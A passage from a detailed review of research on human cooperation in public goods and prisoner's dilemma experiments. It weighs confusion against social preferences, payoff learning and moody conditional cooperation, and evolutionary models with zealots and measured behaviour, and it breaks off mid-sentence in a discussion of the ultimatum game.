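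A preference for cooperation might also produce this pattern. People may tolerate free riders for longer if contributions do more good, which happens in larger groups or when m is higher. Burton-Chellew and West tested several models of this kind, and all fitted the data less well than the learning model. But the comparison used average contributions in each game, so it cannot show how individuals responded to each other. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) also compares a standard game with one in which players had limited information, and finds that simple learning cannot produce the dynamics usually attributed to conditional cooperators.

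Games in which giving is profitable provide better evidence of confusion. If m is above 1, each unit given returns more than a unit to the giver and also helps everyone else, so selfish and generous players should both give everything. In ten such games with 255 participants, people started by giving only 66 per cent of what they had. Some may have held back out of spite, but neither fairness nor generosity explains giving less than everything.

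### Showing earnings but not contributions

Players in most public goods games see both what others gave and what they themselves earned. The two usually rise together, so an observer cannot tell which a player responds to. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, showed players the two separately. The 616 participants played nine rounds in fixed groups of four, with the usual 20 units and a return of 0.4.

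| Shown after each round | Groups | Fall in contributions per round (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | about 1.0 |
| What groupmates gave | 53 | 1.9 |
| Own earnings | 40 | 3.6 |
| Both | 40 | about 3.4 |

Contributions fell significantly faster when players saw their earnings as well as the contributions (p = 0.007). This is hard to explain if everyone understood the rules, because a player who understands the game can work out their earnings from the contributions. However, showing earnings may also have drawn attention to money.

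Burton-Chellew and Guérin call the effect of seeing contributions small or negligible, but their comparison with groups that saw nothing is too imprecise to establish this. The estimated difference is 0.9 points per round, and the interval extends to 2.2, which is more than the estimated effect of seeing earnings. The experiment also measured how fast average contributions fell, whereas contagion concerns whether people respond to each other. A player who follows groupmates up as readily as down may be strongly influenced by them without changing the average.

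### Conditional cooperation with computers

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, had participants play with computers, which cannot benefit from a contribution. According to study figures quoted by ZME Science, 36 of 72 participants were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the computers gave more, 15 never gave anything, and 21 showed some other pattern. Fischbacher and colleagues found the same share of conditional cooperators in 2001 among people who thought about human partners. Participants who misunderstood how to maximise their income tended to cooperate more.

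A later study, *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022), had 845 participants fill in the contribution table twice, once for human partners and once for computers that chose at random.

| | With humans | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Average entry in the table | 6.8 units | 6.0 units |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |

Only 7 per cent cooperated conditionally with humans and gave computers nothing. This figure probably understates how many people care about others, because it excludes people who clearly treat the two differently, such as someone who gives humans ten units and computers two. The averages are more informative, and they differ by only 0.8 units.

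Many participants seem to believe that matching others' contributions earns them more money. When Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked whether a player who wants to earn as much as possible should take the others' contributions into account, only 25 per cent correctly answered no. The answer would be yes in a coordination game, such as choosing a messaging service. Daily life contains many such situations, and people may bring the habit of matching others into the laboratory. Contributions would then be contagious within the experiment, but we would learn little about whether people follow a generous example when they know it costs them money.

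People may also apply a social norm out of habit, whether or not their partner can benefit. The 2022 study acknowledges this, but notes that the same habit could also lead people to cooperate with strangers they will never meet again. In either case, their choices would not directly show how much they value their partners' welfare.

### The case for a real preference

The most direct reply is to explain the game better and see whether people still treat humans and computers differently. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave participants more training and required them to pass a quiz before continuing. People then gave significantly more to humans than to computers, and the shares of free riders and conditional cooperators also differed. The researchers conclude that social preferences play a crucial role, and suggest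 that people who give to computers are mainly following social norms.

Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, object that 74 per cent of participants in one of the two experiments still gave the wrong answer to the question that Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had used, although only 4 per cent misunderstood the game by the researchers' own question. The older question asks whether the best contribution depends on what others contribute, whereas the newer one states what the others have given and asks for the best contribution in response. Someone who mistakenly thinks that others will react within the same round could fail the older question and pass the newer one. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that the experiment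 had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so it cannot show that the training reduced confusion. They also note that people still gave substantial amounts to computers.

These objections weaken the claim that confusion is unimportant, but they do not explain why people gave more to humans. People who misunderstand how their own earnings depend on their choices should make the same mistake with both kinds of partner. The difference is therefore evidence that at least some people care who benefits. Participants in the 2022 study also gave more to humans, though only slightly more. The two sides disagree mainly about how much of the giving this concern explains. Wang, Li and colleagues argue in their reply to Strømland and colleagues that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

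Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, explained to 45 of their 93 students that giving nothing would earn them the most, whatever the others did, and why. Thirty of these 45 were still conditional cooperators, compared with 29 of the 48 who read the standard instructions. When the students had to choose a single amount, those who got the explanation gave an average of 8.0 of their 20 units and the others gave 9.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

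Ignorance does not easily explain why people gave 8 units just after reading that they should give nothing if they want to earn the most. But the extra explanation did not significantly improve their answers to the control questions, so some may not have understood it. The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect, since it could reliably detect only a fall of at least 3.8 units in average giving.

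Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) varied what contributions were worth and describe a quarter of their participants as "strong" conditional cooperators, who matched others' contributions only when doing so raised the group's total earnings. People who merely anchor on the numbers they see, or believe that matching always pays, would have no reason to make this distinction. Fallucchi and colleagues interpret the behaviour as compliance with a social norm. Their evidence supports a real preference for conditional cooperation, though in a much smaller share of people than the 50 to 70 per cent that studies usually identify with a contribution table.

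Other arguments against confusion are less decisive. Fischbacher and Gächter mention an experiment by James Andreoni in which contributions recovered after a restart, which should not happen if people have just learned that giving does not pay. The abstract of a University of Trento talk, *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas*, attributes the recovery to self-interest combined with mistaken beliefs about the payoffs. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports that contributions were far from random and that only 2.8 per cent of participants said they did not fully understand the task. This rules out random choice, but someone who wrongly believes that matching pays would also choose systematically and report no confusion.

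### A learner that never looks at others

Payoff learning can also reproduce moody conditional cooperation, even among players who do not know what their neighbours do or earn. In *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, Takahiro Ezaki and colleagues simulated such players on a lattice with four neighbours each. Each player intends to cooperate with probability p and has an aspiration level A, the payoff that separates a satisfying result from a disappointing one. Players become more likely to repeat a choice that satisfied them and less likely to repeat one that disappointed them.

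If r is a player's average payoff from the four games, satisfaction is

s = tanh(σ × (r − A)),

where the function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and σ determines how sensitive the player is to payoffs. (The article writes β for σ, but it has nothing to do with comparing payoffs between players.) The new value of p depends on what the player did:

- After cooperating, it is p + (1 − p) × s if s is positive and p + p × s if s is negative.
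- After defecting, it is p − p × s if s is positive and p − (1 − p) × s if s is negative.

Finally, players do the opposite of what they intended 20 per cent of the time.

Suppose Ben starts with p = 0.5, and let A = 0.5 and σ = 0.4. Two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns nothing. Ben and all his neighbours cooperate, so r = 3. His satisfaction is tanh(0.4 × 2.5), or 0.76, and p rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.88. Allowing for errors, the probability that he cooperates in the next round is 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12, or 73 per cent. The table shows the result of one update in other cases.

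| Neighbours who cooperated | Ben's next chance of cooperating, after cooperating | Ben's next chance of cooperating, after defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 61% | 27% |
| 4 | 73% | 22% |

This is the moody pattern. Cooperative neighbours raise Ben's payoff whatever he does, and a good payoff makes him more likely to repeat his last choice. After a player defects, the chance of cooperating next falls as more neighbours cooperate, but the fall is much smaller for players who already rarely cooperate. If Ben starts with p = 0.1, his chance falls only from 25 to 20 per cent.

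In the simulations, the pattern appeared when A was between 0 and 1, so that a player was content with mutual defection but not with being the only cooperator. It disappeared at A = 2, where mutual defection is also disappointing and players keep switching. Changing the shape of the network or replacing up to half of the players with permanent defectors made little difference. The match between simulated and experimental levels of cooperation is less impressive, because the assumed error rate alone keeps the simulated level from falling below 20 per cent.

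*Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* (Horita, Takezawa and colleagues, 2017) compared learning models with human choices in a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. The learning models described the choices about as accurately as a model with the moody rule built in. A modeller therefore cannot tell from the moody pattern alone whether people copy their neighbours or learn from their own earnings.

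Planted players could help distinguish the two. If Ben is equally likely to have cooperated or defected, his two responses nearly cancel out. In the table, his average chance of cooperating is 44 per cent when no neighbour cooperated and 47 per cent when all four did. Raising the number of cooperating neighbours from two to three adds less than two percentage points. Suri and Watts found that people gave about 0.2 units more for each extra unit a planted player contributed, roughly ten times as large an effect. Their game and payoffs were not the same, but the difference suggests that people were not just repeating what had worked for them.

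Learning also requires feedback, and people who fill in a contribution table get none between lines. Their entries still rise with the contributions of others. A preference, a norm or a misunderstanding of the game could explain this, but learning during the experiment could not.

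## A model with a few unconditional cooperators and weak selection

Masuda's 2012 model combines two findings from the experiments, that cooperation is contagious and that selection is fairly weak. Since neither favours cooperation by itself, he added a few zealots, players who cooperate whatever the payoffs. The model relies on an asymmetry between zealots and other players. If people copy others with little regard to payoffs, they will often copy a zealot, who will never copy a defector in return.

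### The population and its update rule

The population is very large, and everyone plays the prisoner's dilemma with everyone else. Two cooperators earn R = 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns T > 1. Anyone who meets a defector earns nothing (S = P = 0). For every ordinary player there are y zealots, who always cooperate, so y = 0.05 means five per 100 ordinary players. If x is the share of ordinary players who cooperate, cooperators make up (x + y) / (1 + y) of the whole population.

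At each step, a randomly chosen player reconsiders. A zealot simply goes on cooperating. An ordinary player copies someone from the whole population, with chances proportional to fitness. Fitness depends on the average payoff as in the Moran process described at the beginning:

fitness of a cooperator: F_C = 1 − w + w × (x + y) / (1 + y)

fitness of a defector: F_D = 1 − w + w × T × (x + y) / (1 + y).

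Cooperation spreads if defectors copy cooperators more often than ordinary cooperators copy defectors. The first happens at a rate proportional to (1 − x) × (x + y) × F_C, and the second at a rate proportional to x × (1 − x) × F_D. Cooperation therefore spreads if

(x + y) × F_C > x × F_D.

The zealots appear only on the left, because others can copy them but they copy nobody.

Suppose nearly all ordinary players cooperate, so that x is close to 1. Then F_C is 1 and F_D is 1 + w × (T − 1). The condition becomes 1 + y > 1 + w × (T − 1), or

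T < 1 + y/w.

Masuda's condition for full cooperation is T ≤ 1 + y/w. When it holds, cooperation grows at every level below full cooperation, so it spreads to everyone from any starting point. In explanations based on conformity, cooperation spreads only if cooperators are a majority at the start.

### Five zealots per 100 ordinary players

Let T = 1.5, so that a defector among cooperators earns 50% more than they do. The table shows how many ordinary players cooperate in the long run.

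| w | F_D / F_C when nearly all cooperate | No zealots | y = 0.05 | y = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1/3 | 1.17 | 0% | 49% | 73% |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0% | 10% | 20% |

At w = 0.1, ordinary players copy a defector only 5 per cent more readily than a cooperator, and five zealots per 100 ordinary players are just enough to offset this. At w = 1, players copy a defector 50 per cent more readily, and cooperation falls until ten ordinary cooperators are left for every five zealots. Defectors then have 15 cooperators to copy, but only ten of those can switch to defecting. This ratio of 1.5 balances the defectors' higher fitness.

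Masuda also simulated zealots who do not always cooperate. When they reconsider their strategy, they cooperate with probability p and otherwise copy another player, as ordinary players do. At w = 0.1, cooperation was still nearly universal unless both p and the number of zealots were small.

The process is slow, however. Even if payoffs have no influence (w = 0), five zealots among 100 defectors convert half of them only after each has reconsidered about 15 times, and 95 per cent only after about 63. Masuda suggests that his results may provide a theoretical basis for the cascades that Fowler and Christakis found, but those appeared within six rounds, so the model is more plausible as an account of gradual change in a population.

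### Whether laboratory behaviour fits the model

Masuda defends w = 0.1 as realistic. With w = 0.1 and T = 2, the highest possible fitness is 11/9 times the lowest; a ratio of two would require w = 1/3. But as explained earlier, the laboratory figure he cites for weak selection does not measure how payoffs affect copying.

The curve that Traulsen and colleagues fitted to payoff differences implies much stronger selection. A defector earns 40 cents more than a cooperator with the same neighbours, and at that gap the curve gives the cooperator a 62 per cent chance of switching and the defector a 38 per cent chance. In a large mixed population, full cooperation would require (1 + y) × 0.38 > 0.62, or more than 60 zealots per 100 ordinary players. With five zealots per 100, only about 8 per cent of ordinary players would cooperate.

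The model also leaves out exploration, in which ordinary players who reconsider sometimes choose at random between cooperation and defection, and otherwise copy as before. With exploration added, w = 0.1 and T = 1.5, the long-run share of ordinary players who cooperate is as follows.

| Probability of choosing at random | No zealots | Five zealots per 100 ordinary players |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
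| 10% | 45% | 60% |
| 50% | 49% | 52% |

The last row uses the exploration rate estimated in the laboratory. At that rate, random choice accounts for nearly all the cooperation, and the unconditional cooperators add three percentage points.

Some people are also steadfast in the opposite direction. In a simulation by Majhi, reported by AIP (the American Institute of Physics), zealous cooperators promoted cooperation among ordinary players and zealous defectors impeded it. If payoffs have no influence and there are z zealous defectors per ordinary player, the long-run share of ordinary players who cooperate is

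y / (y + z).

One zealous cooperator for every four zealous defectors yields only 20 per cent cooperation, and any selection in favour of defectors lowers this further. The real ratio is probably unfavourable to cooperation, since free riders far outnumber unconditional givers in contribution tables.

### People who contribute in every round

Masuda does not explain where zealots come from, and notes that they would not evolve in his model. He suggests that they may not care about material payoffs, or may value the outcomes differently from other people. He mentions that people have seen such behaviour in military service and team sports.

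Weber and Murnighan (2008), in *Suckers or Saviors?*, looked for steadfast contributors in data from earlier public goods games. In 35 groups of four that played for six rounds, 12 of the 140 players contributed every time. In a ten-round experiment, they counted anyone who gave something in every round, and found 13 of 40 students when each unit contributed returned 0.75 to every group member, but 6 of 68 when it returned 0.30. Given this difference, many of these people, unlike zealots, evidently took account of payoffs.

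Other members gave more in groups with a steadfast contributor, but the contributor may have kept giving because the others did. Weber and Murnighan therefore ran two experiments in which they planted a contributor in some groups of four. In each of 20 rounds, players gave all or none of their 60 units. Each contribution paid 40 units to every member. After each round, players could see what each of the others had done.

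Weber and Murnighan report large effects, but they compared the groups with planted contributors to only some of the control groups. In the first experiment, they excluded a control group in which one person had contributed in the first 18 rounds. In the second, five of the nine control groups had at least one person who contributed every time, and they treated these groups as a separate category. The remaining control groups were mainly the less cooperative ones. The last column of the table adds the others back, using the published averages.

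| Rounds in which people contributed, out of the last 16 | With a planted contributor | Control groups in the original comparison | All control groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 9.5 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Second experiment | 11.1 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

Across both experiments, people contributed in 65 per cent of these rounds when their group had a planted contributor and 54 per cent when it did not. The planted contributor's contribution rate was 46 percentage points higher than an ordinary member's would have been, so each person's rate rose by about 0.24 percentage points for each extra point. This is close to what Suri and Watts found in networks, though the estimate comes from only 34 groups.

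At this rate, steady contributors recover their costs. An extra contribution costs the giver 20 units, after subtracting the 40 returned. If three others each contribute 0.24 more in response, they add about 0.7 contributions, worth 29 units to the giver. This agrees with Weber and Murnighan's finding that steadfast contributors earned at least as much as people in groups without one. In the usual game with a return of 0.4, however, each contribution costs 0.6 units and the same response returns only 0.3. Self-interest could therefore produce steadfast contributors in small, lasting groups with high returns, but not in a large population where most of the benefit goes to strangers.

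*Partial exploiters sustain cooperation* (2026) describes another possible origin. In its model, unconditional cooperators coexist stably with "hump-shaped" contributors, who give less once others give a lot. A few students in the experiment by Fischbacher and colleagues behaved this way.

### Cooperators who never defect first

*Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) reports a longer experiment that found a different kind of steadfast player. Over 20 weekdays, 94 people played up to 400 games. Each game lasted ten rounds with the same partner, and players then switched to new anonymous partners. The payoffs were T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 1.

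Over the first week, players defected in earlier and earlier rounds, as one would expect of people trying to defect just before their partners do, but after that the trend stopped. About 40 per cent of players continued to cooperate for as long as their partner did, although from the second day on they earned less than the others. Overall cooperation remained above 84 per cent.

Mao and colleagues call these people resilient cooperators. They stop cooperating once their partner defects, so they are not zealots. Their influence also depends on other players paying attention to payoffs. Against a resilient cooperator, a player who starts defecting in round 9 earns 7 + 3 = 10 points in the last two rounds, while one who waits until round 10 earns 5 + 7 = 12. Against someone who plans to start defecting in round 9 or 10, starting in round 9 earns two points more than waiting. Each player must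 weigh the two possibilities, and a large enough share of resilient cooperators makes it unprofitable to defect much earlier.

In simulations by Mao and colleagues, ordinary players learned which strategies their partners used and mostly chose the most profitable response. Without resilient cooperators, cooperation unravelled back to the first round. When 40 per cent of players were resilient cooperators, cooperation stayed stable for 4,000 games, and about 10 per cent were needed to prevent complete unravelling. Resilient cooperators stabilise cooperation among people who respond strongly to payoffs, whereas Masuda's zealots need others to respond weakly. This mechanism requires repeated rounds with the same partner, which Masuda's model does not have.

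### Programmed partners in recent experiments

In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) tested whether the influence of a steadfast cooperator carries over to a new partner. Across two experiments, 4,171 participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a programmed partner and then ten rounds with another person. The researchers told some participants that the first partner was a bot and others that it was human.

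After playing with a partner that always cooperated, people had 1.9 times the odds of cooperating with a new partner in the first experiment and 1.6 times in the second, compared with people whose earlier partner had chosen at random. In the first experiment, both members of a new pair had played with the same kind of partner, so they could reinforce each other. In the second, the researchers paired people regardless of their earlier partners, and the effect disappeared by the third round. A partner that copied the participant's previous move had a larger estimated effect (3.1 and 1.9 times the odds). In the second experiment, this effect lasted until about round 5. People therefore pass on the influence of an unconditional cooperator, but only briefly, and reciprocity may be more contagious than unconditional cooperation.

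Harrell and Traeger also found that people exploited an always-cooperating partner more if they believed it was a bot. Experiments with openly artificial zealots may therefore underestimate the influence of human ones.

A zealot may also have little influence if nobody can see what they individually do. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put one bot in each group of four for ten rounds of a public goods game. The 236 participants saw only their group's total contribution. After adjusting for what others had given in the previous round, the researchers estimated that people gave 1.1 more tokens out of 100 with a free-riding bot than with one that always gave everything (−4.5 to 6.7).

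That adjustment could hide any influence the bot had through its own contributions. But the unadjusted averages also largely overlapped, even though one bot gave 100 tokens per round and the other gave none. In Weber and Murnighan's experiments, by contrast, players could identify the person who consistently contributed.

### Finite populations, other games and networks

In a finite population, a single zealot is enough to ensure that all ordinary players eventually cooperate. Defection can never take over permanently, because there is always a cooperator left to copy, while universal cooperation is permanent once reached. Nakajima and Masuda (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots*, therefore calculated how long this takes. If m is the number of zealots per ordinary player and N the number of ordinary players, the expected number of steps grows in proportion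 to

- N × ln N if T < 1 + m/w
- √N × exp(γN) if T > 1 + m/w, where γ is a positive number that depends on the payoffs, m and w.

The dividing line is the same as in Masuda's infinite population. With T = 1.5, m = 0.05 and w = 1, γ is about 0.26, and doubling the population from 40 to 80 ordinary players multiplies the expected time to universal cooperation by roughly 45,000. Under fast spread, the same doubling multiplies it by only about 2.4. When selection is strong, universal cooperation is therefore certain to occur eventually, but it takes too long to matter in practice except in very small populations.

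Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, used the pairwise comparison rule. Their equation implies that full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma requires

y > exp(β × (T − 1)) − 1.

With T = 1.5, this means about five zealots per 100 ordinary players at β = 0.1 and 65 per 100 at β = 1. At β = 10, it means 147 zealots for every ordinary player, and zealots had hardly any effect in simulations with this value.

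A small minority can increase cooperation more in a stag hunt, a coordination game in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. Once there are enough zealots, cooperating earns everyone else a higher payoff than defecting, and the population tips into cooperation. For the payoffs that Cardillo and Masuda studied, the threshold was about 40 zealots per 100 ordinary players at β = 10 and 8 per 100 at β = 1. The prisoner's dilemma had no such tipping point under this rule in a mixed population, because defection earns a higher payoff however many others cooperate.

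In the hawk–dove (or snowdrift) game, adding zealots can even reduce cooperation when selection is strong, because the best reply to a cooperator is to defect, and ordinary players do so. Under weak selection, adding zealots raises cooperation, as it does in Masuda's model of the prisoner's dilemma.

This reversal resembles Suri and Watts's finding that people with two planted contributors as neighbours gave less than people with one. Their players faced a public goods game in which giving never raised the giver's own earnings, so the theory of the hawk–dove game does not apply directly. But people may have reacted as if enough others were already contributing. Masuda's model cannot produce this reaction, because its players only copy, and every additional zealot is another cooperator to copy. The experimental comparison is too imprecise to refute the model, but it is a reason not to assume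 that the effect of zealots keeps growing with their number.

Networks can make zealots more effective. Cardillo and Masuda simulated 1,000 players with six neighbours on average and placed zealots at random. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose markedly once zealots made up more than a quarter of the population, but only in networks where a few players had very many neighbours, not where players had similar numbers. The result depends on adding up each player's payoffs over all neighbours, which lets a well-connected cooperator earn a great deal. It changed when the researchers used average payoffs instead.

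In *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026), players also influence each other's opinions. In one simulation without a committed minority, the network split into clusters of cooperators and defectors. When the 15 most central players always supported cooperation, everyone ended up cooperating. Because these players were central and also spread their opinions, the simulation does not show what the same number of players could achieve from ordinary positions by example alone.

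## Putting measured human behaviour into evolutionary models

Masuda's model uses two laboratory findings but omits most of how people behave in the experiments. Other modellers have included more of this behaviour. Each had to treat it as either an update rule or a strategy, and their results depend heavily on that choice.

### Measured behaviour as the update rule

In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and three co-authors took the behaviour of the Madrid players as the rule itself. They simulated 10,000 players of three types. Some cooperated 80 per cent of the time and some 20 per cent, whatever their neighbours did. The rest were moody conditional cooperators. If c is the share of a moody player's neighbours who cooperated, she cooperates in the next round with a probability of

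- 0.38 + 0.62c if she has just cooperated
- 0.15 − 0.10c if she has just defected.

For any given mixture of types, cooperation then settled at the same level on every network as in a population without one.

A short equation that treats c as equal for everyone predicts this level accurately. If 5 per cent of players mostly cooperate, 40 per cent mostly defect and 55 per cent are moody, the equation gives 24 per cent cooperation. It probably works because no single neighbour has much effect. On a lattice with eight neighbours, one more cooperator raises a moody player's chance of cooperating by less than 8 percentage points, so clusters of cooperators hardly form.

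This model does not include payoffs, because the researchers had no data on how the probabilities depend on them. Doubling the reward for mutual cooperation would therefore leave the result at 24 per cent. In the ring experiments of Rand, Nowak and colleagues, cooperation was stable only where the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded the number of neighbours, and a rule measured at one set of payoffs cannot reproduce that. The model also keeps the shares of the three types fixed, so the population does not evolve. However, the network did affect how much individual players earned, and over a longer period such differences could change how common each type is.

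Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested whether the result holds for other rules. They simulated seven rules on artificial networks of 1,000 players and on two real networks of email and encryption users. When players compared their payoffs with a neighbour's, the final level of cooperation depended heavily on the network. When players copied a random neighbour regardless of payoffs, cooperation stayed on average at its starting level on every network. They conclude that networks make no difference under any rule that ignores neighbours' payoffs, including rules under which players learn from their own earnings.

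This conclusion is too broad. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* (2017) also simulated players who learn only from their own earnings, but varied the benefit-to-cost ratio and the number of neighbours. Networks then helped cooperation under conditions consistent with an earlier experiment. Cimini and Sánchez report results for payoffs equivalent to ratios of 3 and 5, with ten neighbours per player on the artificial networks. The theory of network reciprocity would not predict a benefit at those values either, though they say that their findings hold for a wider range of payoffs. A player's earnings depend on what her neighbours do, so the network can influence her even if she ignores their earnings.

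### Observed types as competing strategies

If moody conditional cooperation is a strategy, would it survive in competition with others? *On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators*, by Grujić, Cuesta and Sánchez, uses the replicator equation to model competition among the three Madrid types. Players meet in random groups and play so many rounds that only their long-run average earnings count. A type's share of the population grows if it earns more than the population average.

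The results for pairs are promising. The table shows average earnings in cents per round, calculated using the Madrid payoffs and probabilities close to those the experimenters measured. In these calculations, steady cooperators and steady defectors follow their habit 83 per cent of the time.

| Player | With a steady cooperator | With a steady defector | With a moody player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady cooperator | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
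| Steady defector | 7.9 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Moody player | 7.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

Of the three types of player, steady defectors earn the most against steady cooperators. But steady cooperators earn the most against moody players, who keep cooperating with anyone who cooperates. These advantages balance when 11 per cent of the population are steady cooperators, 39 per cent steady defectors and 50 per cent moody. Everyone then earns 2.8 cents. In the last part of the Madrid experiment, the shares were 5, 41 and 54 per cent.

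The agreement is weaker than it looks. The mixture is stable against small disturbances, but a population that starts with too many defectors ends up with only defectors. When Grujić, Cuesta and Sánchez used the exact probabilities from the experiment, the three types did not coexist. The Madrid players also had eight neighbours rather than one, and coexistence becomes harder in larger groups. With three players, it requires somewhat different probabilities. With four, it requires steady types who almost never deviate, and changing one probability by a single percentage point visibly shifts the balance. The researchers found no coexistence with five players and proved that there is none in very large groups.

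In a large group, one person's choice barely affects what the others do next, so whoever cooperates least earns the most. At the measured probabilities, a large group of moody players would cooperate between 31 and 34 per cent of the time. Steady defectors cooperate only 17 per cent of the time, so they would displace the moody players. Grujić, Cuesta and Sánchez stress that moody players can take over even very large groups for some probabilities, but by their equations this happens only if the moody players cooperate less often than the "defectors" do.

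It is also unclear whether the types were in balance. Reports that all types earned about the same suggest that they were, but the later comparison of three lattice experiments found that people who cooperated more earned less.

Grujić, Cuesta and Sánchez mean their equation to describe a period much longer than the session, in which human groups would have developed these strategies through repeated interaction. They see no sign of learning during the session itself and do not claim to describe what happened in it. They suggest that people may treat a group of neighbours as one average partner, so that a strategy suited to pairs survives in groups where it is not advantageous. This would explain the discrepancy, but an experiment would have to test it. Another possibility is that "moody" players follow many different strategies that only look like one when averaged.

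The study explicitly leaves open where moody conditional cooperation comes from. Plain conditional cooperators, who ignore their own last move, give similar results in the same model, but other conditional strategies may not. For example, the "hump-shaped" contributors mentioned earlier can coexist stably with unconditional cooperators. Whether conditional cooperation survives thus depends on which version the modeller includes, and contribution tables contain several.

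### Whether loose attention to payoffs would evolve

The models discussed so far take people's response to payoffs as given. In the model of Couto and colleagues, β can itself evolve. In the short run, each player has a fixed β and plays the same game with the same partner many times. At each step, one of the two compares her payoff with what the other choice would have earned against the partner's current action, and switches with the probability given by the pairwise comparison formula. In the long run, players who earned more through this learning have more offspring, who inherit their β with occasional small changes.

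For example, suppose a prisoner's dilemma has a benefit three times the cost, and mutual cooperation yields 1 and mutual defection 0. Defecting then always yields 0.5 more than cooperating, and a player with a given β ends up cooperating with probability 1 / (1 + exp(β/2)), which is 27 per cent at β = 2 and 8 per cent at β = 5. The table shows the resulting average payoffs.

| Player | Partner has β = 2 | Partner has β = 5 |
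|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| β = 5 | 0.37 | 0.08 |

The better learner earns more against either partner, so β keeps rising. Yet two good learners earn less than two poor ones because both have learned to defect, so learning well is like defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. Couto and colleagues find that β also rises endlessly in most prisoner's dilemmas. The exceptions are games in which defecting against a cooperator gains very little. In those games, a player who sometimes cooperates can make the partner cooperate more often, which can outweigh the payoff lost by cooperating.

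The snowdrift game takes its name from two drivers stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Each would prefer the other to dig, but digging alone is better than staying stuck. Good learners therefore settle into an arrangement in which one digs and the other waits. Suppose Anna is digging. If she stops by mistake, Ben, who learns well, soon starts to dig, and Anna has moved into the better position. She can lose that position if she starts digging by mistake. But a less responsive learner makes mistakes more often when they reduce her payoff less. Poor learning therefore benefits Anna if stopping while she digs would reduce her payoff less than digging while she waits. In these games, and in a second set of snowdrift games, β settles at a finite value, which is 5.58 in the main example of Couto and colleagues.

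In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag is the best reply to a partner who does the same, but it is risky if the partner might not. When the risk outweighs the gain, two good learners mostly hunt hares. A poor learner sometimes hunts the stag anyway and leads a good learner to join in. In the example, β rises to 3.01 and the population then splits, with one part evolving towards choosing almost at random and the other towards always giving the best reply. Average payoffs fall at first and later rise. Couto and colleagues found such splits only where hunting hares is the safer choice. In public goods games with three players, they found all three outcomes (β rises endlessly, β settles at a finite value, or the population splits), depending on how benefits grow with contributions.

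These results do not explain the low estimates from the laboratory. The estimate of 1.20 per euro from the 4 × 4 grid is about 1 on the scale of Couto and colleagues, where one unit is the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. That is well below 5.58 and 3.01. The comparison is rough, because players on the grid could copy their neighbours, whereas players in the model compare their own two options.

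The model also requires β to be heritable, a condition that Couto and colleagues state explicitly but that none of the experiments described here has tested. Grujić and Lenaerts found a much steeper response when players could see their neighbours' earnings, so β depends at least partly on the situation. If people have one general way of learning for all the games they play, its evolution would depend on the mixture of those games, whereas Couto and colleagues study one game at a time. Finally, their simulations do not assume weak selection between generations. When two players compete to reproduce, one with an average payoff only 0.05 higher wins 82 per cent of the time.

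### Fitting selection and mutation to the ultimatum game

A modeller can also start from measured behaviour and look for the intensity of selection and the mutation rate at which a population ends up behaving the same way. Rand, Tarnita and colleagues, in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (2013), did this for a game in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, both are paid accordingly, and if not, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so a selfish proposer should offer as little as possible. In experiments, the average offer is between 30 and 50 per cent, and the average minimum people will accept is between 20 and 35 per cent.

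In the model, each of 100 players has an offer and a minimum demand. Each player plays every other player in both roles, and players with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied. Mutants get a random offer and a random minimum demand. When selection is strong, offers and demands fall almost to zero. When it is weaker, both are substantial, and for many combinations of selection strength and mutation rate, their averages lie within the ranges found in experiments.

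Differences in payoff, as well as chance, produce this result. Suppose one player offers and demands 40 per cent, and another offers and demands 30 per cent. When the first proposes, the second accepts 40 and the first keeps 60. When the second proposes, the first refuses and neither gets anything. The fairer player earns more overall because the refusal costs her 30 and the other player 70. This matters when mutations are so rare that only two strategies are ever present at once. When many are present, it is better to accept everything and to offer enough to satisfy most responders.

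Under very weak selection, Rand and colleagues can calculate the most common strategy exactly. If N is the population size and u the mutation rate, and N × u is more than 1,

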